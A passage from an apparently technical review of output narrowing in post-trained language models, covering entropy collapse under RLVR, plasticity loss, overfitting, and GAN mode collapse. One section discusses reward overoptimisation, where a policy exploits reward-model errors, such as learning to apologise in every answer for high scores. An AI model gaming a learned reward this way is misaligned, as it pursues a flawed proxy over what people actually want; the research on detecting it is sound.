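| Setting | Length in tokens | Avoided collapse, standard sampling | Avoided collapse, with damping |
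|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy held at 1.0 nat | 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 4,000 | 6% | 99% |

Damping random directions did not work as well, so the choice of direction matters. Two language models acting as judges gave similar scores to texts written with and without damping, as long as neither had collapsed. But with entropy held at 1.0 nat, two-thirds of the continuations collapsed despite the damping, so the paper's claim that generation is stable down to 0.8 nats seems overstated.

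Text collapsed even when the software kept token entropy constant, so a progressive fall in entropy can't fully explain looping. The looping was evidently not locked, but the experiment used a base model, so it doesn't show whether changing activations could bring back methods that RLVR had made rare.

Changing a model's activations doesn't always help. When Kong and colleagues steered Llama 3 away from agreeing too readily, its bias towards compliance fell by 58 per cent, but its conversations still converged. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a trade-off between repetition and quality in models that refine a whole text in repeated steps. Its method, which subtracts a single direction linked to repetition, balanced the two well.

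### Loss of plasticity

Locking in the weights would be harder to undo, because further training would work badly too. A loss of plasticity, the ability to learn from further training, differs from forgetting, in which a network loses something it already knew. Researchers use several measures:

- **Learning speed on a new task.** They train a copy of the network on the task and add up its loss along the way. If two copies both go from a loss of 4 to 2, the one that reaches 3 halfway through has learned faster than the one still at 3.5.
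- **Inactive units.** They count the units in the MLP layers whose average activity is, for example, no more than 1 per cent of the average for their layer.
- **Rank.** They measure how many directions the hidden representations use, often as effective rank.

Only learning speed measures plasticity directly. Inactive units and low rank may explain a loss of plasticity, but a network could have either and still learn well.

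Researchers have known for decades that neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed this in image recognition and reinforcement learning. Networks that kept receiving new tasks got gradually worse at learning them, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

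*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how fast it learned, then discarded the copy. They also reset the optimiser before every task, so its accumulated state couldn't explain a slowdown.

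Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest began to slow down after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Larger models first got faster, presumably because the other languages helped, and the largest improved by more than 1.5 per cent. The onset roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the slowdown begins. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by about 77 per cent. The formula predicts a slowdown after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The second figure extrapolates to a model more than 20 times as large as any in the experiment, and the fit had several outliers even within the tested range.

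The slowdown was also small. Differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese often hid it, so the researchers had to choose their test points carefully. A model that learns slightly more slowly has lost some plasticity but is not locked.

Three of the smaller models also slowed down when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task weren't necessary for the slowdown. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages one after another.

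Inactive units can't fully explain the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, and it kept getting worse after the fifth cycle with no increase in inactive units. Weight size and the behaviour of the attention heads didn't consistently match the slowdown either.

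Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not measure the variety of outputs, so their results don't connect plasticity with narrowing. Whitefield and Summerfield (2025), in *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, come closer to a causal test. They trained people and neural networks on a task in which the relevant feature later changed, much like sorting objects by colour and then by shape. Both adapted less well after longer initial training. In the networks, more compressed representations needed more reorganisation. Adding a training objective that made the networks reconstruct information kept more dimensions in use and made it easier for them to adapt. This suggests that narrow hidden representations can make later learning harder, at least on a simple laboratory task.

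### Fragile weights after long pretraining

A model can respond badly to fine-tuning because its weights change too easily, which is nearly the opposite of being locked. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The base model was better after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2.3 trillion. But after instruction fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

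To look for the cause, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each saved version. The noise did more damage to versions with more pretraining. When fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate, models with longer pretraining also lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. Smaller updates reduced the damage but also limited what the models could learn.

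Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat these results as evidence of plasticity loss, and their formula roughly fits both model sizes. But a model can do poorly after fine-tuning because it is rigid and can't learn the new task, or because it is fragile and forgets too much of what it knew while learning it. The noise experiments support fragility, but they don't show that the models had narrowed.

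### Reinforcement learning after too much SFT

Stronger evidence for locking comes from models trained on rewards after a long SFT stage. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder base model with SFT on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 epochs. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each version and tested the models on 40 other problems. Five lengths of SFT and three random seeds made 15 runs.

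| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak Pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 in the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

Versions with a higher Pass@1 after SFT tended to reach a lower peak during GRPO, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Choosing the version with the best Pass@1, as is common, would have given the worst starting point for reinforcement learning.

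The effect looks much smaller in the final evaluation, which used 128 samples per problem instead of 20. The gap between the shortest and longest SFT was 0.044, compared with 0.325 at the peaks. The two sets of scores are also hard to reconcile, because the model with 5.8 epochs scored 0.553 at the end, which is higher than its reported peak of 0.481. A different number of samples shouldn't change Pass@10 on average, so the evaluations must have differed in some other way, and the size of the effect is less credible than its direction.

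Aphale and Liu attribute this to the loss of the training signal. In their experiments, GRPO sampled eight answers per problem, and a problem provides no signal if all eight fail. If each answer succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which reaches one-half when p falls to 0.083. In one run that began after the longest SFT, Pass@1 fell to 0.020 by step 200. At that rate, about 85 per cent of groups of eight would contain no correct answer.

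Even this model partly recovered. Its Pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176 between steps 50 and 200, then rose to 0.331 by step 400. A KL penalty and label smoothing, which makes the SFT targets less certain, did not rescue the collapsed models. Aphale and Liu did not report training a collapsed model on more varied solutions, which would better test whether the collapse is locked into the weights.

The problem also depends on the model. After four different lengths of SFT, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B started GRPO with a Pass@1 between 0.35 and 0.41, far above the danger level. GRPO slightly improved all four versions and did not reverse their order.

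Two other studies suggest that a model's training before reinforcement learning affects how much it narrows. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model already trained heavily for mathematics, lost entropy sharply during reinforcement learning with high-rank updates. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a different preparation before reinforcement learning preserved diversity in mathematics and code and avoided the collapse seen after standard SFT. This is evidence that training can prevent narrowing, but it doesn't show that training can reverse it.

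### Retraining and resets

Olmo 3 provides a more direct test of whether further training can reverse narrowing. The SFT stage for Instruct did not start from the base model but from Think after SFT, which had lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity of meaning. Its developers then trained it on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

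This is good evidence that the weights were not completely locked, although widening the model took a lot of training. The remaining loss of variety may come from the new examples, which were partly generated by a few GPT models and may have been fairly uniform, or from a lasting effect of the earlier training. Training the base model directly on the same examples would help separate these explanations. If its answers were more varied than the retrained model's, the earlier training would be at least part of the cause.

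Long reinforcement learning doesn't have to stop a model from learning, either. NVIDIA researchers, in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and following instructions. Their starting model had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They took several measures to keep it exploring:

- a small KL penalty, with β = 0.0001;
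- a looser limit on how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens;
- the removal of problems that the model always or never solved, which give GRPO no signal;
- a high sampling temperature of 1.2 during training.

Without the KL penalty or other safeguards, entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low. Raising the temperature alone only delayed the drop, while the KL penalty and the looser limit each made it smaller.

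Performance on programming problems still fell suddenly towards the end of the first of eight training runs. The researchers replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's accumulated state, and the model began to improve again. By the end of training, average Pass@1 had risen by 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 13.9 per cent in coding. The reset left the weights unchanged, so they were evidently still trainable. Because the researchers reset the reference model and the optimiser together, we can't tell which of the two had been preventing improvement.

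A reset also replaces the KL penalty's reference with a later and possibly narrower version of the model. Resets can therefore help a model keep learning while it drifts from its original range of answers. The NVIDIA researchers measured entropy and Pass@1, but not Pass@k with hundreds of attempts, so their results don't show whether the model kept its rarer solutions.

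## Whether narrowing is a form of overfitting

Training for many passes over the same problems is also the classic cause of overfitting, and some researchers treat narrowing and overfitting as the same failure. *RLoop* (2025), for example, calls the problem with RLVR "RL overfitting" and links it to forgetting and loss of diversity.

A model overfits when its performance on the training data improves while its performance on new data from the same source stalls or falls. For example, an image classifier has overfitted if its accuracy rises from 95 to 100 per cent on its training photographs but falls from 90 to 88 per cent on other photographs from the same collection. If its accuracy falls only on drawings, the problem is poor transfer, because drawings come from a different source. This definition doesn't involve variety, so any link between overfitting and narrowing has to be shown by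 evidence.

The argument that narrowing in RLVR is overfitting goes roughly like this:

1. RLVR returns to a small set of problems many times.
2. After enough repetition, the model gets better at those problems but no better at new ones.
3. Over the same period its range of solutions shrinks, most of all on the problems it has practised.
4. The model's range therefore shrinks because it fits the training problems too closely.

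There is evidence for each step up to the conclusion, though less than the argument needs.

### Repeated problems and new ones

*Forking* (2026) points out that post-training repeats data in both SFT and reinforcement learning. In one of its experiments, continued training on a small repeated dataset widened the gap between training and validation loss from 0.214 to 2.463. The model had a trainable memory table for short sequences, and freezing the table limited the gap to 0.341. These experiments all used the pretraining loss, even on data meant for RLVR, so they are better evidence about imitation training than about training on rewards.

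Reinforcement learning can overfit too. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards from a program that checked its output. Between steps 430 and 500, around the twelfth pass through the data, its average reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752 on training problems and fell from 0.581 to 0.539 on validation problems. The validation score used one answer per problem, so it doesn't show whether the range of the model's answers also changed.

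But a model can train on the same problem many times without getting worse at new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math in several runs, each on a single mathematics problem. In one run, its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. In another, the model had almost mastered its algebra problem before step 100, yet its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540.

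After about 1,400 steps, and well over a million attempts at the sail problem, the model's reasoning on it became a mixture of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. Some of the gains in experiments like this come from learning to present answers in the expected format, so they overstate the improvement in reasoning. Even so, the gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition soon harms performance on new problems. With the 1,209 problems, in contrast, test scores began to drop while training accuracy was still rising.

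### Twenty passes through the same problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* provides the best evidence that overfitting and narrowing can occur together. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The validation set was MATH-500, which comes from the same collection. In the table, the figure for harder tests is the average of the Minerva and OlympiadBench scores.

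| Measure | After epoch 5 | After epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on training problems | 68.69% | 77.06% |
| Pass@1 on MATH-500 | about 72% | about 72% |
| Pass@1 on harder tests | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 on harder tests | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The first two rows meet the definition of overfitting, but only mildly, because performance on new problems stalled rather than fell. The drop in Pass@256 is a separate result from tests outside the MATH collection, where Pass@1 hardly changed. This run therefore overfitted and narrowed over the same period, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

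Another run in the same paper, which gave correct answers 0.3 times the usual weight in each update, separates narrowing from overfitting more clearly. Between epochs 5 and 20, Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 74.0 to 76.5 per cent while Pass@256 fell from 96.6 to 94.4. On OlympiadBench, Pass@1 rose from 36.3 to 38.5 and Pass@256 fell from 77.4 to 73.7. The model was still getting better at new problems, so by the usual measure it had not overfitted, yet it was losing coverage. These differences are small and come from a single run, and the paper elsewhere reports the MATH-500 Pass@1 for the same method as 75.5 instead of 76.5.

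Stopping that run at epoch 5 instead of epoch 20 would have reduced the drop in Pass@256 on OlympiadBench, relative to the base model, from 4.8 points to 1.1. Early stopping is the standard remedy for overfitting, but this benefit doesn't show that narrowing is a form of overfitting, because stopping early would limit any harm that builds up during training.

### Two meanings of overtraining

The paper uses "overtraining" in two senses, and only the first is ordinary overfitting. For Pass@1, overtraining means continuing to train after the validation score has stopped rising. For Pass@256, it means updating the model on a problem it could already solve within 256 attempts. This second kind can happen the first time the model trains on a problem, and it doesn't require the model to perform better on training problems than on new ones. Most updates in the first epoch were already of this kind.

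The reason is that Pass@256 saturates very quickly. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the obvious estimate of the success probability p is 1/8, and

Pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶

which falls short of 1 by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The rate at which Pass@256 rises with p is 256(1 − p)²⁵⁵. This is 256 when p is 0, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8, so further practice on the problem can't noticeably increase its Pass@256.

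However, one success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of p. If p is really 0.001, Pass@256 is only about 0.23, yet 0.8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will still include a success. The researchers allow for this by treating all values of p as equally likely beforehand and averaging the rate over the values that fit the result. They get 8.73 for a problem with no successes and 0.27 for a problem with one, which is still a 32-fold difference. A problem with no successes in eight attempts may also be solvable. If p is 0.05, all eight attempts fail 66 per cent of the time, but at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

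Saturation explains why most updates can't raise Pass@256, but not why they would lower it. The paper relies on the self-reinforcement of likelier answers to explain that.

To test the account, the researchers trained each model only on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Groups with more successes tended to produce larger declines. The researchers conclude that coverage shrinks because training keeps updating the model on problems it can already solve.

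However, the groups also differ in their feedback. When all eight attempts fail, training can only make those wrong answers less likely, and when all eight succeed, it can only make the sampled answers more likely. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the harm comes from practising solved problems or from rewarding whichever solutions happen to come up, and neither explanation requires overfitting.

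The researchers also counted the problems gained and lost in the ordinary run on Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The base model had solved 711 problems within 256 attempts and failed on 265. By epoch 20, the trained model had lost 152 of the 711 and gained 38 of the 265. The losses are better established than the gains, because the base model had given at least five correct answers to 32 of the lost problems, whereas the trained model gave that many to only 3 of the gained ones. If p had not changed, the chance that five correct answers would all come from one particular evaluation, before or after training, would be only about 3 per cent. Coverage therefore fell mostly because the model lost solutions that the base model could already find, which is closer to forgetting than to overfitting.

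### Narrowing on unpractised problems

In Zhang and colleagues' RLVR run with Qwen2.5-7B, most of the narrowing of written reasoning carried over to problems the model had never practised. If narrowing were only overfitting, it should have been largely confined to the training problems. They measured narrowing by counting fragments of algebra and logic that recurred in at least half of the solutions to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on practised problems and from 840 to 3,476 on new ones, so the increase on new problems was about 70 per cent as large.

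A modest difference remains. Zhang and colleagues used it to build a detector that guesses whether a model was trained on a problem by measuring how similar the model's solutions are to one another. Given one practised and one new problem, the detector would pick the practised one about 70 per cent of the time, averaged over eight models. Rewording the practised problems barely affected the detector, which suggests that the extra narrowing is tied to the problem and not to its exact wording.

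Narrowing could occur even with an unlimited supply of training problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats RLVR as shifting probability among strategies that a model uses for all problems. It proves that once the strategies specialise, every update that raises Pass@1 also lowers success on at least one problem.

For example, suppose that 80 per cent of problems can be solved only by method A and 20 per cent only by method B, and that each method works 90 per cent of the time on its own problems. A model that picks A and B equally often has a Pass@1 of 45 per cent and a Pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. If training makes it pick A 99.9 per cent of the time, Pass@1 rises to 72 per cent and Pass@256 falls to 84 per cent. The scores are the same on practised and new problems, so this narrowing is not overfitting. The theory's weak point is its assumption that the model uses the same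 mixture of methods on every problem. If the model learned to recognise which method a problem needs, it could raise Pass@1 without losing coverage.

Narrowing may depend more on how many answers the model samples per problem during training than on how many problems it trains on. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses in Pass@k were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved. If a model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but a group of eight attempts has only an 8 per cent chance of containing a correct answer. Adding more such problems would not make a group more likely to contain a correct answer.

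In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue for a link. They trained models on the Countdown number game and, every ten steps, kept only the strongest direction of each weight update. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards than this version but did only slightly better on test problems. Ye and colleagues call this "implicit reward overfitting" and suggest that it explains why base models overtake RLVR models at large k.

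But they compare accuracy under two training methods, and accuracy doesn't measure the range of solutions. The discarded directions also carried some useful information. When Ye and colleagues removed them from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, its score for following instructions fell from 78.2 to 74.6 and its safety score from 77.4 to 73.2.

### Four combinations

Narrowing and overfitting can occur together or separately, although one of the four cells below has only an approximate example.

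| | Overfitting | No overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrowing** | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after epoch 5: training success rises, Pass@1 on new problems stalls and Pass@256 falls | Neural collapse: an image classifier's hidden representations narrow while its accuracy on new images rises |
| **No narrowing** | SFT on OLMo-2: effective rank is higher but results on a different dataset are worse (approximate) | Bayesian Boundary Gating: Pass@1 rises and Pass@256 holds steady |

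Neural collapse is a clear case of narrowing without overfitting, since accuracy on new images rose in most of the networks that Papyan and colleagues trained. The exceptions, including two of their three ImageNet networks, belong in the top-left cell. The collapse may be specific to the training data, because Hui and colleagues found it on training images but not on new ones. By contrast, most of the narrowing in written reasoning carried over to new problems.

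The SFT example fits its cell only loosely. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the OLMo-2 versions with more pretraining did worse on a different dataset after SFT, and their win rate against models fine-tuned on that other dataset fell from 14 to 9 per cent. But they did better on new examples from the dataset they were fine-tuned on, so strictly this is poor transfer. In a strict example, a model would do worse on new data from the same source while its variety stayed the same or grew.

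Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method proposed in the overtraining study, weights each problem by how much its Pass@k could still rise with practice. It ignores problems that the model solves in at least four of eight attempts. On OlympiadBench, Pass@1 rose from 28.5 to 37.1 per cent and Pass@256 stayed at 78.5. GRPO reached a higher Pass@1 of 39.6, so keeping coverage meant a smaller gain in Pass@1. These final scores don't rule out a late stall in Pass@1.

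### Exploiting a learned reward

RLHF adds a third kind of failure, called overoptimisation. RLHF trains a language model against a reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising but the true quality of the answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for large numbers of human ratings. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They used its judgments to train smaller proxies, then optimised answers against the proxies and checked the gold score. It first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score R roughly followed

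- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and is back to 0 when d = 4.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This never changes the policy's weights, so the policy can't have overfitted to any prompts, yet the gold score still falls if n is large enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the data is complete, so it doesn't require repeated data either.

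A policy can exploit a reward model's errors on new prompts as easily as on old ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy that learns to apologise will score well on nearly any prompt, so its reward rises on both training and validation prompts. Comparing the two, which is the usual test for overfitting, therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

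Gao and colleagues see overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The flawed measure is the score on a limited sample of data in overfitting, and the reward model's score for an answer in reward overoptimisation. The two overlap when the reward model scores answers badly because it was trained on too few comparisons.

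More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They tested the proxies on 128 prompts not in the training data, with 8,192 answers to each. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the safe KL divergence grows with log M, so 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 6 nats.

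Even unlimited comparisons might not be enough if they don't cover the kinds of answers the policy gives. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model learns from the SFT model's answers, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards different ones. The paper proposes retraining the reward model with more weight on the comparisons most relevant to the current policy.

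An overoptimised policy may also be narrow, such as one that apologises in every answer. But narrowing can occur even when the reward is perfectly accurate, as in the example with methods A and B, where coverage shrinks.

### Measurements that tell them apart

To identify which failure is occurring in a training run, researchers need three comparisons across saved versions of the model. The "trusted score" below could come from people or from an independent check not used in training.

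| Measurement | Overfitting | Narrowing of outputs | Reward overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward on practised problems and on new ones from the same source | Rises on practised problems, stalls or falls on new ones | Can rise on both | Rises on both |
| Number of approaches among correct answers to new problems, and Pass@k at large k | Can stay the same | Falls | Can stay the same |
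| Training reward and trusted score on the same new answers | Both stall or fall | Can both rise | Reward rises while trusted score falls |

More than one pattern can appear in the same run, as in the 20-epoch MATH run. The number of approaches can also fall without lowering Pass@k, because a model may still solve every problem with the approaches that remain.

Comparisons of Pass@k should test both models on the same problems and analyse the differences problem by problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) criticises the common practice of drawing separate error bars around each model's curve. Suppose a model solves five fewer problems after training. If it lost five and gained none, a result at least this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in 32. If it lost 20 and gained 15, the probability would be about one in four.

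For a learned reward, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking the KL divergence from the reference model, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration, and the answers with the most extreme rewards. Held-out accuracy alone can be misleading, because the held-out comparisons usually come from the same older answers as the training comparisons. A better check is to have people compare fresh answers from the current policy and measure how often the reward model agrees with their choices.

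## How it compares with mode collapse in generative models

People often call a language model's narrowed outputs "mode collapse", as in the forum posts of 2022. Researchers first used the term widely for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images or other data. A mode is a distinct cluster of likely outputs, such as images of the digit 7, and a collapsed GAN produces only a few of the clusters in its training data.

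### Two competing networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

V = average of log D(x) over real data + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

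For any given generator, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

With this discriminator, V reaches its lowest value, −log 4 or about −1.39, only when the generator's distribution equals that of the data. For example, suppose half the data are of kind A and half of kind B. If the generator makes only A, the best discriminator gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 1, and V is about −0.95, so the generator would lower V by making both kinds.

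The proof assumes unlimited flexibility and a discriminator that fully adapts after each change in the generator. Real training alternates small steps, which can move the generator in the wrong direction. For example, if the discriminator is fixed at 1/3 for A and 1 for B, the generator's best response is to make only B. The discriminator then adapts to B, and the generator moves back to A. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that the best generator against any fixed discriminator puts all its probability on the sample with the highest score, so each ordinary update is a partial collapse.

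Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator might make many images with the same colours, or several views of the same dog. The tutorial also rejects the popular explanation that the choice of divergence causes the collapse, because GANs collapse even when they approximately minimise KL(data ‖ model), which heavily penalises missing modes. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming reverse KL for narrowing in RLVR, but GAN training and RLVR are too different for evidence from GANs to settle the question.

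### The ring of eight clusters

The standard test for mode collapse uses artificial data with known modes. Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on points from eight Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters) arranged in a circle. The generator moved from one cluster to another and never spread out across them. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes the same pattern: the whole cloud of generated points keeps shifting between modes. When Metz and colleagues "unrolled" the discriminator, so that each generator update accounted for the discriminator's next ten learning steps, the generator soon covered all eight clusters.

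*Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* (2023) uses a version with centres at (cos(2πi/8), sin(2πi/8)) for i = 1 to 8 and a variance of 0.0001 for each cluster. Neighbouring centres are about 77 standard deviations apart, so it is clear which cluster a point belongs to. A cluster counts as covered if at least one generated point lies within three standard deviations of its centre.

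*VEEGAN* (2017) compared four methods on such a ring, drawing 2,500 samples from each model and averaging the results over five runs. Two of the methods, ALI and VEEGAN, also train a network that maps data back to the generator's random inputs.

| Method | Clusters found, out of 8 | Samples close to a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 1 | 99.3% |
| ALI | 2.8 | 0.13% |
| Unrolled GAN | 7.6 | 35.6% |
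| VEEGAN | 8 | 52.9% |

The ordinary GAN produced the best samples but had the worst coverage, much as an RLVR model can have a high Pass@1 but a low Pass@256.

These results depend heavily on the set-up. According to a footnote in the VEEGAN paper, an ordinary GAN can find all 25 clusters in a related test under certain settings. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) reports large differences between individual runs on the ring. Metz and colleagues tested an ordinary GAN on images that combine three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible modes. It covered about 31 modes with a small discriminator and 628 with one twice the size.

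The count also ignores proportions. If 2,493 of the 2,500 samples fell in one cluster and one fell in each of the other seven, the generator would score a perfect 8, although its effective number of clusters would be barely above 1.

### When a narrow result is optimal

A discriminator acts like a reward model that changes in response to the generator. Suppose the generator can make two kinds of output, A and B. If it makes more of A, the best discriminator's score for A falls, and making only A gives the generator a loss about 0.43 higher than making both. An automatic checker in RLVR, by contrast, gives a correct answer the same reward however often the model produces it, so a model that always gives the same one of two correct answers loses no reward.

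Mode collapse in an idealised GAN is therefore a failure to reach the optimum, and better optimisation should prevent it, as unrolling did on the ring. When training only maximises a reward, a narrow policy can itself be optimal, so better optimisation won't necessarily broaden it. Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling supplies some of the feedback that reward maximisation lacks, because it lowers an answer's reward as the answer becomes more common.

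A KL penalty complicates this contrast because the optimum under the penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Most of GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs nearly eliminated one of these answers, so they missed their optimum, as a collapsed GAN does. When rewards are unequal, though, the optimum itself can be very narrow.

The changing discriminator also explains why GANs cycle. Further training keeps moving the generator to a different mode without making its output more varied. In RLVR, a fixed checker never penalizes a language model for giving the same correct answer too often, so there is no similar reason to expect cycling.

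### Missing modes and missing variety

Photographs have no predefined list of modes, so researchers compare generated images with real ones. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) separates two properties. Precision is roughly the share of generated samples that resemble real data, and recall is the share of the real data that the generator can reproduce. If the data have two equally common modes and the generator covers only one, precision is 1 and recall is at most 0.5.

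Their full measure is a curve, because a generator may cover every mode in the wrong proportions. If P is the data distribution and Q the generator's, each positive number λ gives a point on the curve:

precision = Σ min(λP, Q), recall = Σ min(P, Q/λ)

Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the generator makes A 99 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent. Its maximum recall is 1, because it can still make B. But the imbalance shows at λ = 1, where precision and recall are both 0.51. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, point out that several well-known measures give only the extreme values of the precision-recall curve, and propose a way to estimate the whole curve.

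*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses one of these simpler measures. The method embeds 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, then draws a sphere around each generated image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one sphere. BigGAN, a GAN that makes images of a requested category, had high precision but very low recall on lemons, meaning its images were convincing but missed much of the variety in real photographs of lemons.

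Whether BigGAN lost a mode depends on whether we count categories or kinds of lemon as modes. The same is true of a language model that tells only one joke on every topic. Suppose its training data contain ten equally common jokes on each of 100 topics. The table compares it with a model that tells one of the same ten jokes whatever the topic.

| | Training data | One joke per topic | Same ten jokes for every topic |
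|---|---|---|---|
| Different jokes over all prompts | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Effective number of jokes per prompt | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Entropy within a prompt | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |

The model with one joke per topic has kept every topic but lost 90 per cent of the jokes and all variety within a prompt. Kirk and colleagues' across-input measure, which takes one answer from each prompt, would show little or no loss. The model with ten jokes has lost the other 990 and its variety across prompts, but its entropy within a prompt matches that of the data. Anyone claiming mode collapse therefore needs to state what counts as a mode and whether the comparison is within a prompt or across prompts.

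GANs can also lose modes either across all their outputs or among the outputs for a single prompt. The generator on the ring takes no prompt, so it can only lose them across all its outputs. In his tutorial, however, Goodfellow uses "mode collapse" for image generators that make very similar pictures for the same caption.

### Training on earlier models' output

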